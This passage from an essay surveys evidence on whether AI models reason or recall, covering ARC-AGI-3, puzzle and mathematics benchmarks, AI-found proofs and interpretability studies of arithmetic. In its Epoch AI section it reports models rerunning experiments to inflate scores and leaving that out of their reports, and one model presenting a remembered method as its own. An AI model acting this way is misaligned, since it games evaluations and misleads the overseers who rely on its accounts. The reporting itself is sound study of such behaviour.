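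The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats this uneven result as a reason to distrust specially built harnesses, because a high score may reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them. This is a reasonable objection to some harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program's predictions against what has happened, and uses it to plan. With this harness and no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. However, the designers could study those games. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. The harness also supplies the overall method, so Sol's success shows that it can carry out that method, but not that it would have thought of it.

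The objection is much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction. Neither setting contains advice about how to play, and OpenAI's products use both for ordinary work. ARC Prize now reports scores with both harnesses.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its actions. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a single line of symbols and numbers. It then noted which control performed each operation.

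Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A player relying on trial and error would have needed far more actions, so Astra must have formed accurate expectations about the games after only a few experiments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human testers. Astra could plan between actions with no time limit, because the score counts only actions. The testers had 90 minutes for a whole series of games and earned $5 for each one they solved, so they had a reason to save time but not actions.

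The written rules also don't prove how Astra chose its moves, since a model can write a correct description that has no effect on what it does next. Experimenters could test this by changing one of the notes mid-game and checking whether Astra's moves changed to match.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, responded on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he conceded that the model looked "pretty impressive" and was apparently a genuine advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules, and he felt vindicated that Astra builds and uses them.

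Marcus sees the robustness of this ability as the key unknown. Marcus expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. OpenAI had also revealed little about how the system works, which makes its limits harder to predict. Marcus called the response "VERY tentative". ARC Prize agrees that the result does not prove general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

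### Practice on similar games

Astra had not seen the hidden games, but the type of game was public. The Foundation released the first three examples in July 2025, more than a year before Astra came out. A developer could have generated thousands of similar games and used them for reinforcement learning. The Foundation wants its official ranking to cover only models that were not trained this way, but outsiders cannot check whether Astra qualifies without access to its training data.

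There are signs that an earlier model had already learned the format of the previous ARC tests. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out how one grid in each pair becomes the other, then applies the same change to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC does use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

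The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that ARC data was well represented in Gemini's training. It also describes how a developer could exploit a known format by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the model would have little left to work out in the test. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

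Gemini's remark is good evidence that it was exposed to ARC puzzles in training, but weak evidence that practising on them raised its score. The first puzzles had been public since 2019, so Gemini could have learned the colour code from web pages that discuss them.

The report argues more generally that reasoning models can automate a task when they have enough knowledge of the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. ARC-AGI-3 provides this feedback, because a program can check whether a player has won. Practice on similar games could provide the knowledge. Astra's score is therefore compatible with the view that models reason well only in fields that their training covers.

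But practice could not have given Astra the solutions, because the hidden games have largely different mechanics from the public ones and the designers tried to make every game require its own solution. Practice could teach it how to read the grid, what usually counts as winning and which experiments to try first. This would save many actions, as experience with video games does for people.

Astra's success on the hidden games rules out recall and makes it unlikely that the model substituted familiar fragments. It may have used a learned procedure for discovering rules or searched for new solutions. Either would count as problem-solving, since it worked on games with unfamiliar mechanics. The objection about practice concerns how far this ability extends, because the hidden games differed from the training data in their mechanics but not in their format.

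One open entry shows how much a model can do without training on the games in the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a compressed open model with 176 billion weights on a single graphics processor. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, so they remain available when the model's context runs out. Its best score was 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which did not decide the prizes. However, Frieder designed the system for this type of game, so its success doesn't show that the model would explore this way without that system.

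### Rules that contradict common sense

Expectations from practice help less when a game violates them. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one game about office life, working hard does not lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, players know the goal and choose from a list of actions. They play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each, and can use what they learned in earlier rounds.

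The researchers ran eleven models in the same harness, a coding tool called OpenCode. They also recruited college students, 21 to 30 for each game. The table shows some of the results, converted to a common scale. "Improvement" is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
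| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Astra's lower scores here do not contradict its ARC-AGI-3 result, because the scales and harnesses differ. The improvement is more informative, because a model could hardly have known in advance that stealing lunches leads to promotion and had to learn it from the game.

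Another experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5 start each round with no memory of earlier ones, its scores fell by 5.1 points over the course of a game. When its prompt included a complete record of earlier rounds, they rose by 11.4 points. Scores for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, rose by 0.3 points without memory and 16.9 with the record. The gains therefore came from remembered feedback and not merely from more attempts.

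Scores in these games also depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's best-round score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 5's was 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher scores than any model. This comparison favours the people, because the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, while each model's score is an average over three trials. Opus 5.5 did better on the average round than even these selected students.

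Models also repeated more of their previous actions than people did in games that stayed the same from round to round. After their score dropped in one round, the three best students in each game set a personal best in the next 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. In one run, Opus 5 failed several times to combine ingredients into more valuable gems, concluded that such gems were impossible, and kept making the kinds it had made before.

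A player can improve at an unchanging game by repeating whatever worked, without understanding why. In half of the games, the researchers therefore changed the characters, objects or layout after each round but kept the rules the same. They then compared how fast models improved with and without these changes. Claude Opus 5 gained 3.5 points per round with the changes and 4.1 without them. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gained 2.2 and 4.9.

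The records of play suggest a reason for this difference. In one game, the player has to please a series of bosses. Opus 5 learned a rule from earlier bosses and applied it to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker systems had memorised an answer from a few rounds earlier instead of learning the rule behind it, so they chose the menu position that had worked before even though the menu had changed.

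Knowing the rules did not always prevent mistakes. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests. It then gave each guest the first safe room available, which left one of the later guests without a safe room. In the next round, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

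## Problems whose solutions had not been published

Practice on similar games may partly explain why a model masters a new one. Such practice may also help with riddles and mathematics, because models train on enormous amounts of both. Researchers can at least rule out recall of the answer by posing problems whose solutions nobody had written down when the model's training ended.

The easiest test uses questions that people posted online after the model's training cutoff, although a new question may be an old one in different words. A stricter test uses research questions whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Open problems are stricter still, because nobody knows a solution that could have leaked.

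### Puzzles posted after training ended

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people set each other riddles, ciphers and logic problems. The person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks the correct reply. Of the puzzles, 254 appeared on or after 1 May 2026, when the training data of six of the nine models tested had ended. The other three models' training data runs into June, so it may include some of these puzzles.

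All nine models tried the same 255 text puzzles, of which 163 dated from 2020 or earlier and 56 from May or June 2026.

| Model | Training data ends | 2020 or earlier, % correct | May–June 2026, % correct | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Before May 2026 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May 2026 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Before May 2026 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10.1 |
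| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May 2026 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May 2026 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May 2026 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved two thirds of the puzzles that were too recent to be in its training data, so it can solve many puzzles without having seen their answers. But every model did worse on the newest puzzles, which could be because the models remembered some of the older answers.

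The three models with later training data provide a rough check on that explanation. They may have seen the newest puzzles, so if recall explains the fall, their scores should have fallen less. They fell by 15 points on average, compared with 11 for the other six models, which suggests that the newest puzzles were also harder. The check is weak because it involves only three models, and because a puzzle from June 2026 had far less time to spread across the web than one from 2015.

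Puzzles on a website can become harder over the years. Regular visitors learn the standard tricks, so setters may have to hide their answers better. The mix of puzzles can also change. Suppose a model solves 80% of riddles and 50% of ciphers. If riddles make up 60% of the old puzzles and 30% of the new ones, and the rest are ciphers, its score drops from 68% to 59%, even if it has memorized none of the answers and each type stays as hard as before.

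Sharma and colleagues do not claim to distinguish the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty. With only 56 new puzzles, each drop has a standard error of about 8 points. Only the three largest drops are more than twice the standard error, and two of those are from models that may have seen the puzzles.

Another test used 100 puzzles that include a picture. A model that remembers a puzzle could answer it without the picture. With the pictures removed, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of the newest ones, so it showed no sign of remembering the old ones. But only 20 of the puzzles were new, too few to reveal a modest effect.

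### Research questions with withheld answers

Mathematicians often solve a problem months before they publish the solution. *First Proof* (2026) used this delay to test AI systems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions for a week, but the group did not grade the attempts or check how much help the AI systems had received from people.

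*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second set of ten problems, for which the organisers were stricter. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Before choosing the problems, the organisers tried candidates on several leading models, using a service that did not keep the data. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained.

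The organisers then ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around public models. At least two experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor corrections. For two others, the best attempt had a promising approach but a serious flaw. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

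One of the solved problems came from the mathematician Richard Schwartz. A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. In 2025, Schwartz published a proof that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new problem was to find the corresponding limit when triangles in the strip can stretch and shrink, so the published theorem did not apply directly. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

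Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof. Several solutions reused its terminology and labels without citing it. The systems had not recalled the solution, because the adapted proof was unpublished. They had to recognise which paper was relevant and apply its argument to a different kind of map, but the central idea was Schwartz's. They could download some papers during the test, so they may have found Schwartz's paper that way rather than remembered it from training.

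One AI system solved another problem by a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The task was to determine, from an equation for something like the temperature along a rod under constant random disturbance, whether the rod has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it does. The systems also found arguments unlike the human ones for two other problems.

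Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results in the literature. Systems that relied on familiar methods would show this pattern, but people also find such problems easier. The referees noticed that many solutions treated the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A system that had learned what proofs look like but could not complete a proof for the problem at hand would make such errors.

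### Open problems and the check for novelty

AI systems have also proved results that no person had proved. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much arithmetic certain calculations require.

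These proofs rule out recall of the answer only if nobody had published a solution before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers rather than solving the problems itself. This was still useful because the papers were hard to find.

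Computer-checked proofs do not remove this risk, because Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. The best safeguard is to choose famous problems, since specialists would almost certainly have heard of any earlier solution.

A proof can be new and still use old techniques. VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger table, each way of choosing one number from every row and column gives a product. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted. The subtractions make a fast method of computing the determinant possible. According to the new theorem, no comparable method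 exists for the permanent, and the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to divide the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalisation, constructing something that differs from every item on a list. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) dates Strassen's theory to 1986–1991, and Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book".

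Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge nevertheless thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, citing *New Scientist*. Both descriptions can be true, since the difficulty may have been in finding a way to combine the old techniques.

### Which parts of the unit distance proof were new?

Mathematicians have examined in more detail an earlier AI result on a question Erdős asked in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs. Erdős did better with a square grid by choosing a length that occurs in many directions. For example, on a grid of whole-number points, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances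 into 1.

Other lengths occur in even more directions but require a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified its proof, and each commented on it, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In their version, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed ε above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

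The proof starts from the reason Erdős's grid works. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so it gives a direction in which points can be one unit apart. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, also split into two factors and give more directions. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes.

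The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In the simplified proof, a single prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors, and f increases with the size of the system. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the number of directions grows exponentially with f. Every number in the system also corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates. The proof takes the points inside a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which places them all in an ordinary plane. It then shows that:

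number of points ≤ B^f

2 × number of pairs one unit apart ≥ A^f

A and B stay the same as f grows. If A is larger than B, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to the power log A ÷ log B, and this power is greater than 1. For example, if A = 110 and B = 100, the power is about 1.02. The remaining task is to find ever larger number systems that provide enough directions without becoming too sparse.

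Alon and colleagues trace most of these ingredients to earlier work:

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Points from a number system in which one length occurs in many directions | Erdős's grid |
| Using primes that split to produce suitable numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different purpose |
| Endless sequences of number systems that do not become too sparse | Golod and Shafarevich |
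| Making chosen primes split throughout such a sequence | Already known, with stronger results by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Letting the number system grow, with the primes fixed, to place points in a plane | New |

The new step was not obvious. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives essentially the same result, so nothing suggests that a growing sequence would help. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and made no progress. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea daunting because so many choices would have to fit together. Most experts also believed the conjecture, so few were looking for a counterexample.

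### Is a new combination of old methods problem-solving?

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem, which required several surprising ideas.

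By this measure, a short list of hints is consistent with a solver that has wide knowledge and a lot of patience. The model's written reasoning fits this description. Arul Shankar reports that the model moved quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly attempts to build a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. This looks like a search using known procedures, rather than recall or the substitution of familiar fragments. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", whereas Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one.

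The two opinions do not conflict. Mathematicians also build proofs from methods they have learned, so a proof made of known parts can still count as problem-solving. The language models that Ruis and colleagues studied applied learned procedures to questions of a familiar type, whereas here the model had to work out which procedures were relevant and how to connect them.

A second model has come close to the same solution. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a harness built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access and, after 15 rounds of exploration, produced a draft with the same central construction. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available in April 2026, before OpenAI's result, so it could not have learned the proof in training. But the experimenters already knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions revealed this, the model received the first of Gowers's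 hints.

These successes do not show how often models fail. Wood points out that the published proof leaves out all the times AI systems claimed to have a proof and were wrong. According to Daniel Litt, the best independent work by AI in mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. One new proof shows that a model can solve a previously unsolved problem, but estimating its reliability requires a fixed set of problems with every failure counted, as in the second set from First Proof.

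### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery in machine learning. It asked them to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, and compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

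Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over an existing method, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's share is 35% on a more generous assessment, but the 15% figure takes into account that its method made training much slower. Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, obtained a similar result when it gave agents without internet access a different machine-learning task. Some agents did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best resembled published ones.

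Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering its details. They did better on Epoch AI's task, and Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. While working, it searched the provided code for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its account of the method. Without the records of its work, a reader could have thought Astra had invented the idea rather than remembered it.

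Even these models did not match the original paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Since knowing the idea was not enough, the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 may partly reflect trouble carrying out experiments. The standard was also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. Giving human researchers the same task and processor time would make the comparison fairer.

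Sol and Fable 5 were publicly available, while the company models that settled the unit distance problem and VP ≠ VNP were internal. The difference in results may therefore come partly from the models rather than the type of task.

Another likely reason is that proofs give clearer feedback. A proof either holds or has a gap, which a checker such as Lean can find. In Epoch AI's test, the score varied randomly between training runs, so a useless method could look like an improvement. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated almost identical runs until they got better scores, although both had noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its report.

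Some parts of research have no agreed way to score them. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they do not propose a concrete experiment to measure how well AI systems do it.

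## Looking inside: how models do arithmetic and logic

The tests described so far judge models mainly by their answers, but two systems can compute the same answers differently. To add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, one program could look up the answer in a table covering all 10,000 possible pairs, and another could add the digits and carry. No test on these sums could tell the programs apart, but reading their code would. Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights this way, so researchers record the activity inside the network and interfere with it.

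For each token in a text, the network holds a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each list separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. The final list for the last token determines which token comes next.

### Reading information with a probe

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used probes to find out where Meta's Llama3-8B works out problems such as 226 − 68. They recorded the model's activity on problems it could solve. For every layer and token, they trained a separate probe on this activity to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers, then tested it on other problems. Only the probes at the final token, the equals sign, were accurate, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the answer takes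 shape in the second half of the network.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe of Llama's activity might also detect whether 226 is divisible by 7, although this doesn't help the model subtract 68 from 226.

A probe can also work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In their study of four-digit addition, Du and colleagues realised that a trained probe could predict the first digit of an answer well just by memorising which pairs of first digits lead to which result. They therefore read the digit with the network's own output layer, which needs no extra training. In their survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probes revealed many kinds of information inside networks between 2016 and 2019, but they urge care about what to conclude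 from the presence of that information.

### Replacing activity during a run

Patching changes a model's computation, so it can show that the model uses a component. For example, Nikankin and colleagues first ran Llama on 21 + 17 and stored its activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with its stored activity from 21 + 17. If 158 became less likely or 38 more likely, the component had helped to produce the answer. They repeated this for every attention head and MLP at every token, using 100 problems for each of the four arithmetic operations.

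A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final token. There, the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. To check that these components formed the whole circuit, the researchers replaced everything else with its average activity across arithmetic problems and calculated:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − no components) ÷ (whole model − no components)

Each term in the faithfulness formula is the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any answer. If this ratio is 1 for the whole model, 0.2 when every component has its average activity, and 0.9 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. Llama's circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. But the researchers used only problems that Llama solves, and patching whole components doesn't reveal what they compute.

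### Tracing 36 + 59

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* presents attribution graphs as a way around this problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The researchers first trained a substitute for Claude's MLPs, made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers added corrections wherever the substitute's activity differed from Claude's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. This produced a graph of the steps that may have led to the answer. Because the graph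 describes the substitute, they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step influenced the answer.

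For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is correct, but Claude had not used it. When the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process.

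Claude may have seen "36 + 59 = 95" many times in training, so a correct answer alone doesn't rule out recall. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a kind of memorised fact, like an entry in the addition tables people learn, but Claude uses it far beyond written sums. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

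Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but other features responded to the multiplication that followed, and Claude correctly gave 27. If Claude had only stored an answer to each problem, that would not explain why it reuses the features for addition here.

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why Claude attends to one token rather than another.

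### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama's arithmetic. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron was most active on subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers call such a rule a heuristic. They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covered. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implemented heuristics.

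Several weak rules can together pick out one number. Suppose, for 226 − 68, one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 fits a third rule, which favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the correct number should end up with the highest total.

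The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. Results were similar for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

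When Llama got a problem wrong, it activated more heuristics on average than when it got one right, but they gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a general method during training, a change that Beckmann and Queloz describe as "grokking". After a long period of apparent memorisation, a network abruptly begins to succeed on new cases, and its internal workings become simpler. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such switch in Pythia, whose heuristics accumulated gradually. However, their analysis started at training step 23,000 of 143,000, when Pythia could already do arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier switch. They conclude that the models they studied use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

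### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Inside these models, a number has a position on a line and on several circles, like the hands of a clock. A line and one circle together form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circles repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so for a number a the helix contains:

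a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle for 10, every number ending in 6 has the same position. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. For 36 + 59, this works as follows:

| Circle repeats after | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
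| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The model could find the last two digits from the circle for 100 alone if it could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° for neighbouring digits on the circle for 10. The line helps to distinguish 95 from 195.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activity for that number with a helix calculated for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used GPT-J's real activity for the right number. Using a curve without circles raised the score by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activity harmed addition about as much as removing all of the activity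 for that number.

Patching also showed which layers of GPT-J carry out the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

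The helix also doesn't fully explain how the models handle numbers. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it preserved less of the useful information than a general statistical summary did. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so Llama may combine several methods.

The two studies partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to one position on the circle for 10. Claude's last-digit pathway also resembles this circle. Researchers still disagree about whether a single operation combines the numbers or many separate rules do. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find such an operation, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns people can recognise.

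### When do narrow rules become an algorithm?

A set of narrow rules does not meet Chang and colleagues' definition of pattern matching, which allows one part of a problem to be swapped for another only if the whole answer stays the same. A rule about last digits treats 36 and 46 as equivalent, but 36 + 59 and 46 + 59 have different answers. The model has to combine this rule with others to find the sum, and the combination can work on sums that were not in its training data.

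If the rules cover every sum up to 100, they make up a correct procedure for that range. School addition also relies on memorised sums of single digits, but it uses these and the same carrying rule at every position, so it works on numbers of any length. A rule for answers between 150 and 180, however, doesn't help with an answer near 15,000. The more a model depends on such rules, the more new ones it needs as numbers grow.

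Testing longer numbers would therefore help, but neither study did. Both used numbers that the models read as single tokens, which for Llama3-8B means up to 1,000. A failure on longer numbers could have causes other than narrow rules, since the model would have to combine several tokens into a number before adding. Small errors could also accumulate, as they can in Tower of Hanoi, but accuracy would then fall gradually as the numbers grew. A sudden collapse just beyond the lengths common in training would be better evidence of narrow rules.

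Patching could make this test more informative. If the same components compute each digit of a long sum, and replacing their activity changes each digit in the expected way, the model is reusing a procedure. If each sum length or digit position depends on different neurons, the model has probably learned separate rules.

### How a network stores a wrong answer

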